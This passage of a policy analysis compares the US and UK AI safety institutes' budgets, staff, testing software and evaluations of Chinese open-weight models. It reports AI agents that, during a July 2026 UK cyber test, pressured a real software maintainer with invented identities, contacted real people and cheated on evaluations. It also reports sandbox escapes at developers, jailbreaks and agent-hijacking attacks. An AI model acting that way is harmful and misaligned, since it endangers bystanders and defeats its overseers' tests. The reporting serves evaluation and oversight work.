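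The loan was meant to last only until fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). Stopgap laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's funding level. Unless CAISI has some of the loan left, "eight times" is now probably more accurate than "six times".

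The proposals for more money have made little progress. President Trump's $27 million request combines an $11 million base with $16 million for rapid tests of frontier systems, work on Chinese models and assessments of progress at home and abroad. H.R. 9363, a bipartisan House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

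The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the idea because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that barred the committee from exceeding $20 million. Both explanations may be true. In July Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", but did not name a sum.

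The other bills are no closer to becoming law. A draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST, but Transformer reported that a clause overriding state AI laws had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, would also put the centre into law. It would have CAISI assess AI systems with "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", so the centre would still depend on developers for access as much as it does now. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses with this Congress.

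IFP's $84 million estimate is almost exactly what Britain spends, partly because IFP compared its estimates with staffing at peer institutions, including UK AISI. Its minimum estimate is more informative. IFP thinks CAISI would need $26 million a year just to run basic evaluations and draft baseline standards, and CAISI had a little over half of that.

### CAISI's staff and what it can pay them

CAISI's headcount has to be estimated. Transformer describes UK AISI as "more than three times" its size. If that counts all 200 people at UK AISI, CAISI has fewer than 67. If it counts only UK AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI has at most a few dozen. The budget also suggests a small staff. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors. Transformer nonetheless reports that CAISI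 is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

The two governments' pay ceilings are almost the same. The top salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal staff, was $195,200 in 2025. The New York Times converts the £145,000 at the top of the British scale to about $195,000. US agencies can add bonuses, but total pay needs special permission to exceed $250,600, the top of the separate scale for senior officials. NIST also has a few ways to pay senior scientists higher salaries. So the two institutes can offer a good engineer similar pay, even though the British institute's budget is about six times CAISI's. The larger budget lets Britain hire more engineers, and it seems to spend more per employee, since its staff is only a little more than three times the size of CAISI's.

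CAISI can get around slow hiring in some of the same ways as UK AISI. Federal agencies can use a direct-hire procedure for technical AI roles until 2028, and they can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. H.R. 9363 caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte tried to remove the cap in June, but withdrew that amendment too because the right number was not clear. The Senate bill has sections on expanding the authority to hire such experts and on auditing temporary fellows.

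### Movement between developers and institutes

The best-documented hires from developers are the most senior ones. They include Leung and Irving in London, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who used to lead work on model alignment (getting models to behave as intended) at OpenAI. The New York Times describes UK AISI's wider staff as coming from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but does not give proportions.

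People hired from developers may bring in knowledge that an institute lacks. According to the New York Times, developers give UK AISI's researchers no information about how they train and build their best models, so a former employee may be the only person at the institute who has seen it done. That is a strong argument for hiring from developers, but it depends on the job the person did there. Leung led a governance team, which would have taught her a lot about how a developer makes decisions and probably less about elicitation. Irving's and Christiano's research is much closer to what an institute tests.

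UK AISI can evidently train or find people for this work without a developer's help. Xander Davies, who leads a red team there, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, but one case doesn't show how often the institute finds or trains such people.

The other reading is that the recruits bring the developers' outlook with them. UK AISI studies cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, much the same dangers that developers worry about in public. But the New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak how fast AI was moving, so the government was working from the developers' account of the problem before it hired any researchers. Some recruits work on other questions,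 and two of the 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's list study AI's effects on society. Finding out whether former developer staff narrow the agenda would require knowing who proposed each line of research, which the institute does not publish.

Another worry is that staff may hope to return to industry, and their terms of employment encourage this. The New York Times reports that some call working at UK AISI a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase when he told Congress how CAISI should recruit. Someone on a 24-month appointment has to think about the next job almost from the start, and developers will be among the most likely employers. Even the director is not bound to a fixed term. The expected term is three years, but according to the advert this does not bind either side.

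However, people who gave up millions to join are unlikely to be driven mainly by money, and a harsh test result might not harm their job prospects. UK AISI says it has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of its staff's former employers, and Davies says companies fix the problems and become stronger for it. A developer may well want to hire the person who broke its safeguards. Leniency would more likely show in what testers leave out of a report or agree not to publish. The institute keeps much of its work private, so the available evidence can't rule out that kind of leniency.

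There are few records of people leaving for developers. Leung has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Conrad Stosz, once CAISI's acting director, went on to write a standard for independent testers. The careers page lists two former research leaders, Irving and Yarin Gal, but not where they went. The clearest move to a developer was from another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science. Matt Clifford resigned as its chair after joining Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards against a conflict of interest lasted five days and that MPs wanted to know how the arrangement had been cleared. His case shows that Britain's rules can let a public official take a job at a developer before dealing with the conflict, but it is not evidence about UK AISI's testers.

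Shares are a stronger test of the rules, because they tie a person's wealth to a company even if that person doesn't plan to return to it. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake after joining UK AISI and told the New York Times that the decision was "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. At that value, a stake held throughout would have grown up to 225-fold, before dilution by later investors. American rules also make recruits sell most of their shares in technology companies, and the America First Policy Institute says this is one reason experts stay away.

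The same think tank proposes easing the problem by letting specialists work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their industry jobs, starting at the Pentagon. This would do a testing institute more harm than good. A part-time tester still paid by a developer would bring fresh knowledge but would also have a direct interest in the result. A cooling-off period could not help, because the tester would still be working for the developer.

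A career at a developer can also become a political problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If appointments depend on which companies the administration favours, the government will lose some of the people who know most about frontier models, however much the centre can pay.

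Headcount can't show how much expertise the institute has. It counts a software engineer the same as a specialist in biological weapons, and four of the 15 appointments on the Civil Service Commission's list are in software engineering. It also doesn't change when a beginner replaces an experienced person. The first 24-month appointments on the list end in spring 2027, which will test whether the institute can retain its departing specialists' knowledge.

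## Testing tools the institutes built themselves

Software can preserve some of what departing staff know. A test written as code still runs after its author's 24-month appointment ends, as long as a colleague understands it. UK AISI's best-known software is Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, which it released in May 2024.

### How Inspect runs a test

Two teams can ask the same model the same questions and get different scores because they wrote different code to record and mark the answers. UK AISI's Inspect gives them common code. The *Inspect* documentation divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. It can be a single call to the model or an agent, in which the model repeatedly reasons, takes an action and reads the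 result. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text or by having a model judge it. The judge is the model under test unless the tester picks another.

Agents also need tools, such as the ability to run commands on a computer, and they need a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where those commands run. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Testers decide separately which tools the model gets, how hard it would be for the model to break out onto the host machine, and what it can reach over the network.

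Suppose a tester builds a hacking test from 20 challenges. In each one, the model has to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, on a deliberately vulnerable computer. The solver is an agent that can type commands and submit up to three answers, and the scorer checks whether a submission contains the flag. The model finds 12 flags, a pass rate of 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20), or about 11 percentage points. The range within two standard errors is 38% to 82%, so the test can hardly be used to distinguish a mediocre hacker from a very good one.

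Halving the error takes four times as many challenges, and good challenges take a long time to write. Running each of the 20 challenges five times takes less work, but it may not help. Applying the formula to all 100 results gives an error of about 5 points, but if the model solves the same 12 challenges every time, the extra runs add no information about how it would do on new ones, and the error is still 11 points. Most real tests fall somewhere in between. UK AISI has released two tools for this problem. HiBayES is a statistical method for results that come in groups, and optstop keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough.

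The solver's settings can change the score more than chance does. If each submission independently has a 30% chance of finding the flag, allowing three submissions raises the model's pass rate to 66%. Raising the time or computing limits has a similar effect. Inspect leaves these choices to the tester, so it makes a skilled team's work faster and more consistent but doesn't improve an unskilled team's elicitation.

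### Who uses Inspect, and who maintains it

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the fullest explanation of why a tester would switch to Inspect. Apollo, a British firm that tests AI models, already had its own framework. Its staff expected that switching would mean losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features and spending weeks moving their old tests across. They switched after a three-month trial because Inspect would give them features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken them months to build, and because common software makes tests easier to share. Inspect's developers also impressed them, sometimes adding a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

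METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use Inspect too. UK AISI has also helped METR, Apollo and CAISI adopt its sandbox software, so the US government relies on the British government in this one area.

Some developers also use Inspect. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, lists Anthropic, DeepMind and the makers of the Grok chatbot among its adopters, but doesn't say how much they use it. Anthropic's testing tool Petri is firmer evidence, because The Decoder reports that Anthropic based it on Inspect. In Petri, one AI model plays out a scenario with the model under test and another judges the transcript for bad behaviour such as deception. According to Anthropic, UK AISI in turn made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and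 UK AISI built its own software on top of Petri to make the scenarios look more like real use.

Developers could easily write their own framework, so their use of Inspect is good evidence that UK AISI can build software that specialists want. The skill didn't come from a frontier developer. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, had founded RStudio, a company that makes data analysis tools. But this is skill in software design, and a company that runs its tests on Inspect learns nothing from the government about what its model can do. Petri reflects more of its maker's thinking. UK AISI can write its own scenarios, but it works within a structure that Anthropic devised for auditing its own models.

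Inspect needs constant maintenance because developers keep changing their models and how outsiders connect to them. UK AISI's change log includes fixes for errors that occurred only with certain Claude or Gemini models. Without such fixes, testers could mistake a software fault for a model's failure. More than 240 people have contributed code, according to UK AISI, and Allaire's nonprofit, Meridian Labs, now develops Inspect jointly with the institute. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Because Inspect's code is open, neither Meridian nor a developer could take it away from UK AISI, but the institute would have to do more of the work itself if Meridian stopped.

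The ready-made tests that run on Inspect have been harder to fund. The collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 public tests on subjects from mathematics to hacking. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced it in November 2024 as a project with two outside groups, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and UK AISI then paid Arcadia to maintain it. In an appeal for donations in autumn 2025, Arcadia said it had asked for enough money for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000 for three months, a rate of about £210,000 a year, or roughly 0.3% of the institute's current budget. Donors gave the $50,000 that Arcadia was asking for.

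Before making its appeal, Arcadia collected detailed feedback on the collection from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Users complained that tests crashed, that badly configured tools went unnoticed and that models sometimes cheated without the scorer catching it. Many therefore repeated the quality checks themselves. UK AISI staff also praised the collection in statements supporting the appeal, and one researcher called it core to his work. Government testers were evidently skilled enough to find these faults. But the institutes used the collection during important pre-deployment tests while its upkeep depended partly on private donations, which reflects less well on them.

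### Secret tests and simulated networks

Developers can download everything in Inspect Evals and train on it, so the institutes need tests of their own. UK AISI has built many, including RepliBench, a set of tasks on models copying themselves; SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of its container; and a suite of narrow hacking tasks. UK AISI's reasons for withholding material concern weapons and cyberattacks, so its biological, chemical and hacking tasks are the most likely to be secret.

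UK AISI's most elaborate tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to reach a goal, such as a protected file, by completing many steps without human help. Ranges are much harder than single challenges because errors accumulate. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time, and can't retry, completes all ten only about 11% of the time. UK AISI had two ranges of its own by March 2026. It also published *Inspect Cyber*, a package that saves test builders from rewriting the same setup code for every test.

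Ranges quickly become too easy for the strongest models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range UK AISI had built. Completing a range shows only that a model is at least that good, so the institute's ability to measure the strongest models depends more on how fast its staff can build new ranges than on the ranges they already have.

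Keeping a test secret keeps its tasks out of models' training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of tasks it has never seen. If a fifth of the tasks were in its training data and it solves all of those, its score rises to 52%, and it looks more dangerous than it is. In a test of safeguards, the error is more worrying, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in the test will look safe but may still answer similar ones. Secrecy matters most for these tests because developers have an obvious interest in passing them.

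But only the institute's own staff and a few trusted partners can examine a secret range for faults. Hundreds of people can look at Inspect's code, and users of Inspect Evals found faults in its tests because they could open them and see how they worked.

### What CAISI has built and what it borrows

CAISI's own tools deal mainly with agents. In an attack known as agent hijacking, an attacker tries to take control of an agent by planting text in the emails or documents it reads. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) described how CAISI had built a copy of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Its staff could then hide attacks among the files and see whether an agent obeyed them. CAISI has published an improved version of the code.

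CAISI has also built a system that generates new attacks on AI models. A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is, since a real attacker who fails will try something else. The system uses evolutionary search, which starts with a set of attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. This measures how much effort it takes to break a model, which allows a fairer comparison between models than a pass rate. The idea is good and technically demanding, and the system is probably the best evidence that CAISI's small staff can design tests as well as run them.

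CAISI gets most of its other testing tools from partners. It receives private benchmarks through research agreements with organisations such as METR, Scale AI, RAND and SecureBio, and returns improved versions. A UK AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia said CAISI started from the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. An error in that version could therefore have appeared in both British and American results. CAISI also leads a task force of federal agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, that provides national security expertise.

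Borrowing this much makes sense for a centre with a budget of around $15 million, and its staff must understand other people's benchmarks well enough to improve them. CAISI's dependence on developers' permission is harder to escape. The attack system is CAISI's own, but CAISI needs the developer's permission to use it freely on a closed American model. Its agreements with frontier developers waive the companies' terms of service so that its staff can try to break their models.

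### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and another left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files left behind.

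UK AISI compared a new cyber range with an old one in 122 runs using seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 runs they took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because some agents built on what earlier ones had left. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

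No agent broke out of its sandbox. UK AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Because of secrecy, nobody outside the institute could have spotted the faulty prompt. If the agents had given up, UK AISI might have recorded the runs as evidence that the models were less capable than they were.

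The institute had much of the knowledge it needed to prevent this. Its sandboxing guide, published a year earlier, treats network access as a risk to control separately, and its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. On 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff concede that they had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough.

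UK AISI's staff also had not told the agents to keep away from real people, because they thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training. This is the more serious mistake for an independent tester, because UK AISI exists partly to check whether that training works.

The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action, because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own.

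UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Its staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the institute has started monitoring tests as they run. It also reviewed how it designs tests, after promising in August to check that every task can be solved by the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

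Developers had similar accidents that summer. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, broke into another company's servers and stole confidential information, and that faulty test environments gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems. OpenAI also described an incident at Irregular, a contractor that tests its models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target in one challenge happened to share its name with a real website, and a model hacked the real site.

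UK AISI's engineers therefore did no worse than those at companies with far more money. Testers at Anthropic, Meta and Irregular had not intended their models to reach real systems, whereas UK AISI knew that its agents were online and misjudged what they would do there. That is a smaller engineering failure but a larger evaluation failure, because predicting how a capable model will pursue a hard goal is closer to UK AISI's specialty than configuring a server. Its staff learned from the mistake, and by late September they had built simulations to test whether new models would attempt the same kind of attack on a software project and had used them to test GPT-6 Astra.

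UK AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR is well placed to do so because it built its testing platform on Inspect and uses UK AISI's sandbox tools. For the same reason, it may have made some of the same assumptions as UK AISI.

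## Tests of Chinese models made without the developer's help

Repeating UK AISI's July tests would require Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the same access to the same models. Anyone can test a model with public parameters without the developer's permission, and most of the strongest such models are Chinese. CAISI published six evaluations of these Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with UK AISI. These evaluations are the clearest evidence of what government testers can do alone, because no Chinese company had to grant access, advise on the tests or comment on a draft.

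### Running a downloaded model

To publish a model, a developer uploads its parameters, also called weights, to a website such as Hugging Face. Testers download them to their own or rented computers, load them onto specialised chips and send the model questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). CAISI used a format that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights take up about 700 gigabytes. They fill five Nvidia H200s, one of the chips CAISI used, which hold 141 gigabytes each. That is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a centre with around $15 million a year.

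According to the appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff chose the one-byte format because Z.ai seemed to use it for its own customers. They followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning as it works. To check for mistakes, they repeated two tests on which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced its results. On mathematics they used a prompt written by Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI therefore still used the developer's knowledge, but only what Z.ai had already published and could not take back.

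Testers who run a model themselves also keep their questions private. Since the downloaded files never change, another team can repeat the test on the same model years later. But the company's own service may behave differently from the downloaded copy, and CAISI warns that this difference matters most for tests of security and safeguards.

### Six evaluations, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The first evaluation covered three models from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had become popular worldwide in early 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), some of them public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. On software and hacking tasks,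 the best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. One American model also did similar work for 35% less money, on average, across 13 benchmarks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, its most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. When requests used a common jailbreak, wording that gets past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of the overtly malicious ones, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's announcement did not compare any of these results with DeepSeek's own, though CAISI made such comparisons in later evaluations.

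In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It compared the model with the same DeepSeek models and with GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss on eight benchmarks. CAISI called Kimi K2 only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, but the gains were uneven. Kimi K2 scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, and no higher on another, Cybench, where it got 40% and GPT-5 got 73.5%. On one set of competition mathematics problems it beat every American model tested.

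CAISI had also expanded its test of political content. Staff asked questions in four languages and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. Kimi K2's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI published no security or cost results for this model, and no comparison with Moonshot's own claims.

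CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published findings on 1 May that contradicted the developer's. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, produced one of the widest gaps. DeepSeek's V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, they were much closer, at 74% and 81%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or the older test may leave the best models little room to pull ahead. Either way, CAISI used a test that DeepSeek had never seen and found a gap that DeepSeek's figures did not show.

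CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped those on which V4 did well. V4's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, is less certain than it looks because it is a statistical estimate from part of the set. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI judged closest in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI reported nothing on V4's security or political content.

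Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment a month later. CAISI compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI added ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It tests how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, or exploits, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw, with credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

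Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI also rated it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also reported new information on hacking, hijacking and safeguards, which Z.ai had not covered.

Some of CAISI's results were favorable to GLM-5.2. CAISI took 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, picked the best one against each model on a practice set and then measured its success on new scenarios. None of the 31 ever hijacked GLM-5.2. The model resisted CAISI's own attack-generating system better than other open models did, but less well than closed American ones. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to continue on ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording did not sound criminal.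 It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI published no results on cost or political content.

The assessment of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is the least independent of the six. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised the weights. The testers must therefore have accessed the model on computers that somebody else controlled, and they ran only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. The assessment covers only hacking, not cost or political content. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

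Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had published a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 six days earlier, and the two institutes did not explain the difference. Kimi K3 never ran an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other test, The Last Ones, models try to break into a simulated company network in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

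The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain the gap. The institutes' tests cannot show whether it does, because they measure what a model does, not how Moonshot trained it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its weights two weeks later. On its *GLM-5.3* page, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training and had more than doubled on exploitation benchmarks. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulations, attackers using simple techniques got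 past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### From test scores to months behind

CAISI summarises a Chinese model's ability as the number of months it lags behind the American frontier. It first puts the results of many different tests on one scale using item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so the model has an even chance when θ equals δ. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures, then rescales the abilities so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

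In the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rating of 800 and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6, rated 999, should solve it 76% of the time. Whole benchmarks show smaller gaps because they also contain tasks that both models find easy and tasks that neither can do. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only about 4.4 times as high.

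CAISI plots ratings against release dates to measure the lag in months. It fits one straight line through the American models that set new records, starting with OpenAI's o1, and another through the Chinese record-setters. The lag is the time between the two lines at a given rating. A rough version of the calculation needs only two American models. CAISI put V4 about level with GPT-5, which gives GPT-5 a rating of roughly 800 in August 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April 2026, so the frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or about 58 points a month. V4 also came out in April 2026, which puts it about eight months behind.

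CAISI's margin of error on V4's rating, 28 points either way, would change this estimate by only half a month. The choice of tests matters much more. If V4 had matched Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's benchmarks implied, its rating would have been 999, which is 261 points below the frontier. That would put it four and a half months behind on the same line, although Opus 4.6 was only two months old. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 had just raised the frontier sharply, and a straight line spreads that jump over the months before it.

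CAISI weighted five subjects equally in rating V4, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only current test of abstract reasoning, so this one set of puzzles probably counted for about a fifth of the rating. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, which had no test of abstract reasoning, the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Some of the apparent narrowing of the lag, from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, may come from the change of subjects.

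CAISI also depends on American developers for some of its benchmarks. OpenAI developed two of the nine used in the GLM-5.2 assessment, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience. CAISI built five, but three of those are school-level mathematics contests on which every model in the comparison now scores at least 95%. Only the other two, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, still show differences between models.

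### What other testers found

In July 2026, UK AISI made its own estimate, for hacking only. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to specialist level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months before V4. The second kind was a simulated network. On one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even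 when it was released. UK AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and gives their results less weight. It also warns that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. The two institutes reached this result separately, on largely different tasks, which is a good sign for both. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they did not both use Inspect.

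| Who estimated, and when | Models and subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026, all subjects | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
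| Epoch AI, after GLM-5.3's release | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

The private estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the general gap had grown slightly from the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the hacking gap at the top of UK AISI's range. The gaps found outside government seem close to those the institutes published, except on general ability, where CAISI's eight months for V4 is twice Epoch's average. CAISI probably found a larger gap partly because it used private tests, on which V4 did badly.

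The institutes' tests also qualified some of the enthusiastic press reports. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at about half the cost. On a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 scored 51, against 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that in a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 did slightly better than two set-ups of Anthropic's coding agent at finding one type of software flaw. GLM-5.2 could find some flaws about as well as an American model, but CAISI's ExploitBench result shows that it was much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack.

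Companies can also have the advantage of a private test set. Irregular, the contractor whose misconfigured test let a model hack a real website, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the most Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

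### Comparison models and configurations

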